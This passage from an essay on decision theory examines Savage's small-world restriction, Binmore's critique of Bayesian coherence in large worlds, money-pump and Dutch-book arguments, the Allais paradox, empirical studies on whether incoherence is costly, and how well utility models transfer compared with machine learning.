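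Binmore explains why Alice should want to be coherent by looking at how Savage thought people should arrive at their probabilities. Suppose Alice gives a new product an even chance of success. She thinks a trial in one town is as likely to go well as badly, and that her estimate would rise to 0.8 after a good trial and fall to 0.4 after a bad one. These answers conflict, because her present estimate should be the average of 0.8 and 0.4, which is 0.6, but it is 0.5. She might decide that she is too pessimistic now, or that a bad trial would discourage her more than she first thought. The axioms do not determine which number she should change, but the conflict gives her a reason to think again. Savage revised his own answers to a set of choices after the economist Maurice Allais showed him that they were inconsistent.

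Binmore calls this process "massaging". If Alice completes it for every piece of news she might receive, her opinions will be coherent because she has thought everything through. Bayes' rule then only saves her from having to remember what she decided to think in each case.

The last premise is that nobody can complete this process in a large world. Binmore gives two reasons. The first is that the task is intractable. Twenty possible pieces of news, each of which may or may not arrive, can combine in more than a million ways, and Alice would have to consult her judgement about every combination. She could reduce this problem by checking only the most likely combinations. The second reason is that some news will concern possibilities she has never considered, and she cannot check even a sample of those. When such news comes, Binmore says, she would be foolish not to think again, and she may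 reach opinions that Bayes' rule would never have produced from her old ones. He concludes that coherence in a large world is no longer evidence of careful thought, so there is no general reason to treat it as the whole of rationality.

The middle premise is the weak point. Alice learned something useful from a single inconsistency, long before she had examined every contingency, so coherence may have some value even when that examination is incomplete. The argument does refute the claim that a person who updates by Bayes' rule from an arbitrary starting point has done all that reason requires. It doesn't show that any other method does better in large worlds, and Binmore doesn't say that it does. He still considers Bayesian decision theory as good a modelling tool as any other, and arguably better.

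He compares the theory's defenders to people who apply Euclid's geometry to the whole earth. In a field, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees as nearly as anyone can measure. But a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way around the earth from each other, has three right angles, or 270 degrees in total. The axioms' success in a field was no evidence that they would hold for triangles of that size.

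The comparison makes this point well, but geometry's errors are much more predictable than decision theory's. On a sphere, a triangle's angles add up to more than 180 degrees, and the excess is proportional to the triangle's area. For a triangle of one square kilometre on the earth's surface, the excess is about a millionth of a degree, so a surveyor knows when she can ignore it. A decision-maker has no formula for how far her answer may be wrong because of something she left out, and a single omission can turn the best option into the worst.

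In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son Sam, who works on probability models for business, defends small worlds against John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty*. Sam Savage agrees with them that it is naive to model a large world as if it were small. But he compares small models to paper aeroplanes, which teach people something true about flight, while an airliner made of plastic blocks looks right but does not fly. He also compares them to arithmetic. Knowing that 1 + 1 = 2 does not make anyone an accountant, since accountants must also watch for fraud, but nobody could do the job without it. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abandon probability for storytelling. It does not challenge Binmore's conclusion, because Binmore objects only to treating small-world models as sufficient for large worlds.

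### What Savage wrote

Binmore and Gigerenzer both cite Savage as an authority for restricting the theory to small worlds, and Sam Savage reads his father the same way. Binmore writes that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory anywhere else. Both phrases come from a page where Savage contrasts two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it".

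Taken to its logical extreme, he wrote, the first proverb demands that a person consider every possible policy for the rest of his life, in minute detail, and choose one now. He called this task utterly ridiculous because no human being could come close to doing it. People cannot even plan a picnic this way, he added. But he said the principle, though preposterous if carried to extremes, was still the proper subject of his book. People cross bridges as they come to them by artificially confining their attention to a world so small that they can look before they leap.

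Binmore uses the proverbs to distinguish two kinds of world. According to the abstract of his earlier paper, *Making decisions in large worlds*, a world is small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if there are some bridges that a person cannot cross before coming to them. Savage, by contrast, uses the proverbs to describe two ways of handling the same world, and in his account people use small worlds when they cross a bridge. Binmore also writes in the abstract that Savage meant the second half of his book to supply different ideas for large worlds, and that those who know of this attempt usually judge it a failure.

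The restrictive reading is correct about practice. Savage expected people to apply his theory only to small, isolated problems. He could give no general rule for choosing those problems, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. But he kept the single, all-inclusive decision as an ideal that small worlds are supposed to approximate, and he never said that a different standard of rationality applies outside them.

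The obstacle he described on that page was also mainly the amount of work, and he did not discuss states that nobody can conceive of. He came closest to that problem a few pages earlier, when he considered using a single world large enough for every purpose, the entire history of the universe. His most serious objection was that this idea is vague, and he suspected that nobody could make it precise without losing its universality. If he was right, his ideal is itself not well defined. The case against applying his theory to unforeseeable events may be strong, but later writers made most of it.

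### When a small world gives false probabilities

Later in the book, Savage tried to say what makes a small world satisfactory. His example is a man called Jones deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats the enjoyment from each option as certain. But the convertible is worth having only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the money. The consequences in the small world are therefore gambles themselves. Savage analysed this by comparing the small world with a "grand world" that includes everything, although he said he was speaking of the grand world tongue in cheek.

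He found that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still misrepresent what a person believes. In a simplified case, Jones thinks that a sunny summer and a wet one are equally likely. A convertible would be worth 3 to him in a sunny summer and 1 in a wet one, so its average value is 2. He is offered two raffle tickets. The first wins the convertible if the summer is sunny, so it is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him. The second wins it if the summer is wet, so it is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

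Now suppose an analyst treats the convertible as a fixed prize worth 2. She sees that Jones values the sunny ticket at three quarters of that, and concludes that he gives a sunny summer a probability of 0.75. Her model will predict his choices between these tickets perfectly, since 0.75 × 2 is also 1.5. Savage proved that this holds in general. But if she uses that probability to advise Jones to pay 70 pence for a ticket that pays £1 in a sunny summer, he will lose 20 pence on average by his own beliefs.

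To rule this out, the advantage of one prize over another must be the same, on average, whichever small-world state is true. Numbers drawn from a drum usually meet this condition, but weather, illness and inflation often don't. The numbers have no bearing on how much anyone would enjoy a car. Savage thought there was little danger of being misled in practice, but he could not find a usable test that avoided taking the grand world too seriously, and he called this "ground for caution". *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) notes that in a published exchange with the economist Robert Aumann, Savage said this part of the book showed he was aware of the difficulty in assuming that a consequence has the same value in every state.

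Links between small worlds cause a related problem. According to *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, Savage's axioms make it optimal to maximise expected utility within each small world only if the gambles in different small worlds are independent. An oil worker might find oil shares attractive when she considers them alone. But her decision table for the shares leaves out her job, and she could lose both her job and her savings if the price of oil collapses.

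### A distinction that reverses a decision

A manager must decide whether to launch a product. She thinks a good market and a poor one are equally likely. The launch is worth 10 in a good market and −4 in a poor one, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. Not launching is worth 0, so she should launch.

Then a colleague mentions that a good market may attract a rival. The manager thinks a rival would enter with probability 0.6 and turn the gain of 10 into a loss of 10. She now divides the good market into two states.

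| State | Probability | Launch | Don't launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good market, no rival | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| Good market, rival enters | 0.3 | −10 | 0 |
| Poor market | 0.5 | −4 | 0 |

The expected utility of launching is now 2 − 3 − 2 = −3, so she should not launch. She still gives the market an even chance of being good, and has only made a distinction she had overlooked. The decision reverses if she gives the rival any probability above 0.3.

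Further detail may reverse it again. Suppose that if a rival enters, there is an even chance that a larger company will buy the manager's firm, which would make the result 20 instead of −10. A rival's entry is then worth 5 on average, and the launch is worth 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5. So adding detail does not bring her steadily closer to the right answer, and she cannot tell from the table whether she has added enough.

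On Savage's account, the manager made a mistake in the first table. The 10 should have been the value of launching in a good market after accounting for everything, including rivals. By her own later estimates, that value was 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2. If she had used it, the first table would also have given −3, and dividing the state would not have changed the result. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) describes this reply as a retreat to an ideal in which the numbers already reflect every consideration. It argues that, for real people, taking more into account can change the choice, and that this is "a fact of life". It proposes treating every decision as provisional and enlarging the model as deliberation goes on, much as a reasoner in non-monotonic logic can withdraw a conclusion when given new information.

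Joyce (2009), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with a neat solution to the problem of small worlds. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a broad description, such as "we launch in a good market", must equal the average value of the more detailed descriptions it covers, weighted by their probabilities. This requirement rules out the manager's 10 once she has opinions about the rival, but it cannot help her before then because she has no detailed values to average.

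Savage and Jeffrey can both say what the right number would have been, but Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, doubts that there always is one. He thinks people construct their probabilities and utilities, and the small world itself, when they analyse a problem. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains the difficulty with another car buyer, who can't say how much a new car is worth to her without first judging how likely she is to lose her licence or become too ill to drive. Utilities she already had might take all this into account. But if she has to construct them, it may be impossible to ensure that they match the ones she would construct after thinking in more detail.

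Shafer therefore regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a decision to a gamble in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be strong or weak, and sometimes another kind of argument is better. Before trusting the 3, the manager can ask how her launch differs from a bet on a coin. One obvious difference is that a successful launch can attract competitors. Shafer proposes replacing utilities with goals, which a person decides to value whatever else happens. This avoids hiding probabilities inside the values, but few goals are that unconditional. Even keeping the firm in business might not be worth it if the owners had to sell their homes.

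An economist who shares Friedman's view might reply that the manager only needed to assign more probabilities, including one for "something I haven't thought of". This can help. Suppose she gives that possibility a probability of 0.1 and reduces the probabilities of the two original states in proportion. The launch is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, plus a tenth of what it would be worth if something unforeseen happened. It remains the better choice unless the firm would lose more than 27 on average in that case. If she knows that the firm cannot lose more than 20, she can go ahead without identifying the unforeseen event.

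But this calculation assumes that her figures for the listed states are sound. The rival was part of the good market, a state she had already listed and valued at 10, so adding a probability for "something else" would not have corrected that value. Theorists have developed more elaborate ways to represent unknown possibilities, but any of them must deal with details missing from the listed states as well as states missing from the list.

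### A coin outside the model

Experience does not always correct a poor model. Binmore notes that Bayesians often appeal to theorems guaranteeing that a learner's probabilities will converge on the true ones as data accumulate. These theorems hold only if the set of possible states is finite and the learner starts by giving each state a positive probability. If she has left out the true state, her model is misspecified, and Bayes' rule can make her increasingly confident of something false.

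Suppose a learner believes that a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.7, and considers the two equally likely, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail divides them by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. A head and a tail together multiply the odds by about 1.31.

Statisticians usually add up the logarithms of such factors. The log odds that the coin's bias is 0.7 rise by about 1.253 with each head and fall by about 0.981 with each tail, so with a fair coin they grow by an average of about 0.136 per toss. After 10 heads and 10 tails, the learner gives odds of about 15 to 1 that the bias is 0.7. After 50 of each, the odds are about 800,000 to 1.

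She will then pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next toss is heads. She values it at almost 0.7, but it is worth 0.5. Over a thousand such bets she expects to gain about 100 but will lose about 100. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout, and her beliefs are consistent.

The statistician Robert Berk published the general result in 1966. Under certain technical conditions, a Bayesian learner whose model leaves out the truth eventually concentrates her belief on whichever of its hypotheses are closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much lower the log probability of the data is under a hypothesis than under the true process, on average per observation. For a fair coin, the divergence is about 0.087 for the 0.7 hypothesis and 0.223 for the 0.2 hypothesis. The difference, 0.136, is how much the learner's confidence grows per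 toss.

The closest hypothesis in this sense may not lead to the best decision. If the learner had become certain of 0.2, which is further from the truth, she would have refused to pay 0.6 for the ticket and lost nothing.

Bayesians can reasonably reply that a sensible statistician also checks her model. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so she also checks how well each one fits the data. If the bias were 0.7, she should see about 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the chance of 50 or fewer would be about 1 in 45,000. The 0.2 hypothesis fits even worse. She should conclude that both are wrong and allow for other biases. This is easy with a coin because she can include every bias between 0 and 1 from the start.

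The check does require her to step outside the model, since she can't use Bayes' rule to decide when to doubt her list of hypotheses or what to add to it. The check may also reveal a problem too late. After 10 heads in 20 tosses, she is already about 94 per cent sure of 0.7, while the chance of so few heads under that hypothesis is still nearly 5 per cent, which many statisticians would consider only weak grounds for suspicion. And she can check her hypotheses only against the observations she has. Sam Savage recalls that Europeans thought black swans impossible until explorers found one in Australia in 1697. Until then, a check against their records would have found nothing wrong with the hypothesis that all swans are white.

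## Whether consistency pays

The learner who left the fair coin out of her model kept losing money even though her beliefs were consistent. Defenders of the axioms argue that a clever trader can always take money from someone whose preferences or beliefs are inconsistent, whatever the world is like. If so, the axioms would seem to apply in large worlds as well as small ones, since people in both want to avoid needless losses.

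### Sixty dollars for the same contract

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates the claim with a 1955 job offer. The candidate holds contract A, a full professorship with a salary of $5,000. The dean could also give him contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, or contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case he gets a better title for only slightly less money. But he prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 matters more to him than the title.

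The dean charges $20 for each change. The candidate pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

This works only if each change is worth more than $20 to the candidate and he accepts every trade that improves on his current contract, without considering what the dean will offer next. The dean also has to know the candidate's preferences to choose which contract to offer.

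Someone whose probabilities are inconsistent can be sold a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses her money whatever happens. Suppose she gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and a dry day 0.6 as well. She will then pay 60 pence for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains, and 60 pence for one that returns £1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays £1.20 and collects £1, so she loses 20 pence whatever the weather. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the weather to do this. If she had given each a probability of 0.51, she would have lost only 2 pence, so small inconsistencies need not be expensive.

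### A candidate who looks ahead

A candidate who knows all three offers in advance can protect himself by reasoning backwards. If he accepted the second offer, he would hold B at the third and would pay to return to A, leaving him $60 poorer with the contract he started with. If he refused the second offer, he would have C and be $20 poorer. He would rather have C and lose only $20, so he will refuse the second offer and can safely accept the first. He ends up paying $20 for a contract he likes better than the one he had. Gustafsson agrees that the standard argument fails against someone with this foresight.

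He then changes the offers. The dean now proposes to leave the candidate alone with A for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if he refuses that too, to swap A for C, both for free. The candidate reasons backwards again. At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So he is now choosing between B and A less $20, and he prefers A less $20. He pays to keep a contract that he could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson describes a longer series in which the victim pays more than $1,000,000, provided that small changes in money do not alter his circular preferences.

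A post on the forum LessWrong, *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that the victim of the standard pump acts as if each choice were his last. He could instead consider the whole series of offers, decide to refuse them all, and keep to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and it would defeat the second scheme as well as the first.

Gustafsson replies that a resolute candidate faces a problem at the last offer. He holds A but prefers C, the dean offers him C for nothing, and no later trade can hurt him. If he refuses, he acts against his own preference to follow an earlier plan. If he no longer prefers C to A, he has escaped exploitation by giving up his circular preferences, as Gustafsson thinks he should.

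This reply relies on Gustafsson's premise that only the options still ahead should affect a choice. The premise is sensible when applied to money already lost, but it is less obviously right for someone who made a plan because he foresaw the temptation, and who will be $20 better off for keeping to it. Circular preferences are safe for someone willing to act on past plans, so a critic can keep them by rejecting the premise.

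Gustafsson assumes that if a set of preferences would force someone to pay for what she could keep for free in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. He does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean, or that consistent preferences are useful. His assumption extends the argument to large worlds, although the pump is a very small world, because the candidate must know every offer in advance and the contracts must cover everything he cares about. Someone who thinks rationality means doing well in the circumstances people actually face can reject the assumption, and will want to know how often inconsistency leaves people worse off.

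Gustafsson also defends completeness, the axiom that looked weakest earlier. Suppose the candidate cannot rank a post abroad against A, and still cannot when A pays $20 less. He might swap A for the foreign post, then swap that for the lower-paid A, without acting against a preference. But his preferences don't require him to make the second swap. To make the loss unavoidable, Gustafsson needs a longer series of offers and a further premise, that a person should not risk a worse result with no chance of a better one.

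He treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, in reply to the complaint that nobody can rank everything. Similarly, a calculator has a method of addition rather than a stored list of every sum. This reply works for options a person hasn't yet compared, but not for options they can't yet describe.

### Allais's gambles and Savage's second thoughts

The most famous choices that break the axioms come from Maurice Allais. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) is about his encounter with Savage at a Paris colloquium in 1952. In a common version of these choices, a person chooses between gambles whose prizes depend on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

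| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they would rather have a million for certain. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because a 10 per cent chance of winning is hardly worse than 11 per cent and the prize is five times as large. But no set of utilities fits both preferences. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that

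0.11 × u(1) > 0.01 × u(0) + 0.10 × u(5)

once the 89 tickets that pay the same in both have been subtracted. Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 means exactly the reverse.

Savage himself made both of the popular choices. In a passage reprinted in 2016 as *Allais's paradox*, he granted that introspection about such cases suggests his theory is unsatisfactory as a norm. But when he listed the gambles' prizes by ticket number, he saw that tickets 12 to 100 could not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between a sure prize and a 10 in 11 chance of one five times as large. He found he wanted the sure prize, decided that his preference for gamble 4 had been a mistake, and switched to gamble 3.

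A trader could use Gustafsson's method to exploit a person who also wanted the sure prize on those eleven tickets but still preferred gamble 4 to gamble 3. Suppose she holds gamble 4, and the trader asks for $20 to leave her alone. If she refuses and the draw falls among tickets 1 to 11, he will offer her a sure million in exchange for her chance of five million. She knows that she would accept, and that this would turn gamble 4 into gamble 3. So she pays the $20, although she could have kept gamble 4 without paying by refusing both offers.

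A defender would say that Savage's change of mind is a good example of what the axioms are for. They revealed a conflict he had not noticed, and he resolved it in a way he was happy with. But in 1974 Tversky and the psychologist Paul Slovic had people make choices like Allais's, gave them arguments for the answer they had rejected, and asked them to choose again. The most common response was still to break Savage's principle. Someone might reasonably say that tickets 12 to 100 do matter, because they determine whether she would be giving up a certain million.

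In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) examine the structure of Savage's reasoning and defend it against the philosopher John Broome's criticism of arguments that assume people can reason their way to rationality. But they also conclude that his reasoning does not support the idea that behavioural scientists can identify and counteract errors in other people's preferences. An observer with a list of Savage's choices would not have access to his reasons for changing his mind.

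### The search for people who lose money

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the literature on several kinds of inconsistency for evidence that inconsistent people suffer in practice. All three are psychologists who oppose using coherence as a universal standard.

| Inconsistency | Publications found | Evidence of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circular preferences | 107 | nobody continually exploited |
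| Choosing one gamble but putting a higher price on the other | 1,036 | four studies tested for it |
| Choosing differently when the wording changes | 11 from the search, plus 237 that cited an earlier review | indirect signs in a few negotiation studies |
| Reversing a preference when a third option appears | 200 | none |

The second of these, called preference reversal, is easy to exploit. Suppose a woman with $2 is choosing between two lottery tickets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. She prefers the first, but values it at $3 and the second at $5. A trader sells her the second ticket for $5, leaving her $3 in debt. The trader then swaps it for the first ticket and buys that back for $3, so she has lost her $2 and has no ticket.

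In the four studies that tested for a cost, experimenters traded against participants in this way, and most participants learned quickly. In the first, a third of choices were reversals at the start, but fewer than 5 per cent were after the ninth round. In the second, only 2 of 54 participants still showed reversals after three rounds. In the third, reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. In the fourth, reversals remained as common as before, but the average loss from each fell by 39 per cent.

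Arkes and colleagues also wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers in 2011, asking for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved further scrutiny. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets that broke the conjunction rule, the rule at issue in the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar with real payoffs.

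This evidence against the axioms is weaker than the number of articles suggests. Of the 1,036 publications on preference reversal, 1,032 did not measure costs, so they cannot show that costs are absent, as Arkes and colleagues acknowledge. The trading experiments, however, show that inconsistent people can lose money until they learn. Participants learned from immediate losses repeated several times in an afternoon, but someone who chooses a pension once has no such chance to learn. In one study with real money but no trader exploiting the participants, reversals did not become less frequent over six rounds, but they did in several similar experiments.

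Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 problems and found that those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average, even after adjusting for their attitudes to risk. A person can be perfectly consistent and still earn very little, for example by always taking the smallest safe payment.

The best evidence on the other side comes from an economics paper, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv, Müller and colleagues, 2014), which tested more than 1,000 members of a Dutch household panel. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. The cost of a point in each account changed from one choice to the next.

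Suppose a participant can split her budget between red and blue points. The whole budget first buys either 100 red or 50 blue, and she takes 20 red and 40 blue. Later it buys either 50 red or 100 blue, and she takes 40 red and 20 blue. Each time, she could have bought her other combination with a fifth of the budget left over, so no ranking of the combinations fits both choices. She also wasted money, because red and blue are equally likely to pay, which makes her two combinations the same gamble. In the first choice, she could have bought 40 red and 20 blue and spent the rest on 20 more red.

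The researchers scored participants' consistency by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove such contradictions. A consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, and the association held after they controlled for differences such as income and education. Arkes and colleagues do not discuss the study, and their search terms were poorly suited to finding it.

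The wealth difference is large, but it compares different households and does not show what a household would gain by becoming more consistent. Careful people may both save more and take more care in an experiment. Wealth may also lead to consistency, if people with investments get more practice at this kind of problem. And a high score does not mean that a participant chose well. Someone who put everything in red every time would get a perfect score, even when blue points were cheaper and just as likely to pay.

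Research on broader tests of decision-making has the same difficulty. A 2005 study found that people who did badly on a set of judgement and decision problems also took more harmful risks, but it did not separate incoherence from other kinds of error. *Decision-Making Competence: More Than Intelligence?* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) suggests that such tests may also reflect motivation, control of emotions and experience, any of which could improve a person's life directly. *Rethinking Rationality* (Pothos and Pleskac, 2022) still reports a lack of evidence that people's actual incoherence leaves them worse off, but it bases this on Arkes and colleagues, not on new data.

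### Animals that choose in a circle

Consistency helps some animals. Male *A. burtoni* fish watch their rivals fight. If one rival beats a second and the second beats a third, an onlooker can infer that the first would beat the third, and avoid challenging a fish likely to injure him.

But an animal can also do best by making circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Arkes and colleagues describe a 2007 model of this by Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer. The animal in the model uses one unit of energy in each period, can store up to 40 units and starves if its reserves reach zero. It chooses between patches where it may find two units of food.

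| Patch | Chance of finding food | Chance of being killed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.00001 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.00001 |

With reserves between 15 and 38 units, the animal does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. This looks absurd because C is at least as good as B in both respects, so if B is worth the danger, C should be too.

The circle appears even when reserves are the same for all three choices, so the energy reserves that Arkes and colleagues emphasise cannot be the whole explanation. The more likely reason is the animal's future options, if it will go on facing the same pair of patches. With C available, it can stay in the safe patch until its reserves run low and then rebuild them quickly in C. Ignoring predators, an animal that moves to C with 15 units left has about a 1 in 14 million chance of starving before its reserves are full. In B the chance is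 about 1 in 20, so an animal that has only A and B must start using the dangerous patch much sooner.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston developed this idea in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), showing that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can violate transitivity when the food in front of it indicates what will be available soon. Suppose a nut gives 10 units of energy and takes ten minutes to eat, a beetle gives 7 and takes six, and a seed gives 4 and takes two. In lean times the animal can gain a quarter of a unit a minute elsewhere, so over ten minutes it gets 10 units if it starts with the nut, 8 with the beetle and 6 with the seed. In times of plenty it can gain a whole unit a minute elsewhere, and the totals are 10, 11 and 12.

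If nuts and seeds appear together only in times of plenty, and the other pairs only in lean times, the animal gets the most food each time by choosing the nut over the beetle, the beetle over the seed, and the seed over the nut. A biologist who offered it the same pairs in a laboratory might see only irrational choices.

A defender of rational-choice models can reply that the animal is not inconsistent, because a seed in times of plenty is a different option from a seed in lean times. The economist Amartya Sen raised the same issue with the example of a dinner guest who would take an apple from a basket of two but refuses the last one because taking it would be rude.

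But if any redescription of the outcomes were allowed, nobody would ever break the axioms. The candidate could say that a full professorship offered after an associate one was a different job. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same unless it is rational to care about the difference. This restriction is sensible, but the consistency axioms do not determine which differences are rational to care about, so someone has to judge. An observer who does not know about the dinner guest's manners or the animal's food supply cannot tell whether the guest or the animal is being inconsistent.

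### Consistent and mistaken

Binmore's roulette player was consistent but wrong, and the same combination can be disastrous in public policy. Arkes and colleagues give the example of someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1 per cent sure that it does. They cite an estimate that a similar belief in Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa led to some 330,000 deaths, because the government failed to provide timely treatment. Someone who was 99.9 per cent sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1 per cent sure that it does not would be inconsistent, since the two add up to more than 100 per cent, but would have been a much better guide to policy.

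Coherence is mathematically connected to accuracy. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between each probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0, and add the squares, so lower scores are better. The woman who gave 0.6 to both rain and a dry day scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whatever happens, while giving 0.5 to each would have scored 0.50. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better in every case. But the gain here is only 0.02, and a coherent forecaster can still score much worse than she did. One who gives 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to a dry day scores 1.62 if the day turns out dry.

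Binmore's point that there are too many combinations of news to examine also holds for beliefs. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, which makes 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs to compare. At one second a pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the more than six years they state. Comparing every pair would still miss some contradictions. Any two of the statements "Ann is in the museum or at the concert", "she is not in the museum" and "she is not at the concert" can be true together, but all three can't.

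A partial check of consistency can still be useful. Suppose a man thinks that 5 in 100 men like him have prostate cancer, and that a screening test detects 80 per cent of cancers but also gives a positive result for 20 per cent of healthy men. Out of 100 men, he should expect 4 with cancer and 19 without it to test positive, so a man who tests positive has a 4 in 23 chance of having cancer, or about 17 per cent. If he says 60 per cent, at least one of his figures must be wrong, though he can't tell which from the calculation. His figures could also all be wrong even if he says 17 per cent.

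Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, to estimate probabilities about the PSA test for prostate cancer. They checked the answers for consistency using Bayes' rule and for accuracy against the medical evidence. Arkes and colleagues report that the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The study covered one small group and one test, so the correlation could well differ elsewhere. Among the men, beliefs about the test's benefits and harms also did not explain who had taken it, so the study cannot show that either consistency or accuracy led to better decisions.

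## Predicting choices in new settings

Expected utility theory could still help forecast what people do, whether or not consistency makes them better off. Milton Friedman proposed judging theories by their predictions alone, but some predictions are much harder to make than others.

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people in Zurich for their certainty equivalent for each of 50 lotteries, which is the sure sum they consider as good as playing the lottery. She can choose the utility curve that best matches all 5,000 answers and measure how closely it fits. Good fit is weak evidence for a theory, because a theory with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost anything. She can also choose the curve using 4,500 answers and predict the other 500, which is out-of-sample prediction. Or she can use the Zurich curve to predict how people in Nairobi will value lotteries that nobody in Zurich saw, which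 economists call transfer. She needs at least some success at transfer to claim that the theory generalises.

### The case against utility curves

In *Risky Curves*, Daniel Friedman, Isaac and colleagues (2014) reviewed decades of evidence on utility functions. They accept that the theory would give good advice in a sufficiently simple world, but put its power to predict out of sample "in the poor-to-nonexistent range". They also found no convincing cases where it predicted better than naive alternatives.

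Economists measure a person's aversion to risk by how sharply her utility curve bends, and the bend should be fairly stable. Friedman and colleagues' main complaint is that a curve estimated in one task often fails to match her choices in another. They compare utility curves to phlogiston, the fluid that chemists once used to explain burning. Phlogiston seemed to have positive mass in charcoal and negative mass in mercury, and its supporters could always account for the data by adding another adjustable quantity.

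Friedman and colleagues think Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, the main rival to expected utility, has the same problem. In this theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. Friedman and colleagues count at least six free parameters in the theory. They report that when analysts penalise models for extra parameters, the best model is often a one-parameter version of expected utility or simply the lottery's average payout, which needs no parameters. The economist Catherine Eckel was persuaded, and wrote in a review of the book that expected utility still dominates economics despite decades of research that fails to confirm its predictions (Eckel, 2016).

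### Forty-four groups of people

Liang (2025) reports in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine learning algorithms can now outperform classic economic models at predicting bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages. If predictions are the only remaining reason to use these models, this seems to weaken the case for them.

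Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested whether the algorithms keep their advantage when the setting changes. They collected certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants in 14 experimental papers, averaging about 2,750 answers per group. Every lottery had two possible prizes with stated probabilities.

Their version of expected utility has one adjustable number, for the bend in the curve. It treats losses as a mirror image of gains and ignores existing wealth, so it already resembles prospect theory a little. Their version of prospect theory has four. Two of these bend the curves for gains and losses, and the other two, δ and γ, turn a stated probability p into a decision weight:

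w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, for example, a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 9 per cent.

The algorithms use no theory of choice. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $20, and predicts the average answer within each group. Kernel regression predicts from the answers to the most similar lotteries in its training data.

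In the first test, the researchers split each group's answers into ten parts, fitted each method on nine and used it to predict the tenth. Each algorithm beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times as large as the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times as large.

The researchers then fitted each method to one group's answers and used it to predict another's. Suppose a method fitted in Zurich is typically wrong by $6 in Nairobi, which is its transfer error. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, the researchers divided the transfer error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieves when fitted directly to the Nairobi answers. If that is $4, the normalised transfer error is 6/4 = 1.5. They also divided the transfer error by the same method's error when fitted in Nairobi. If that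 is $5, its transfer deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2, so new data from Nairobi would help only modestly.

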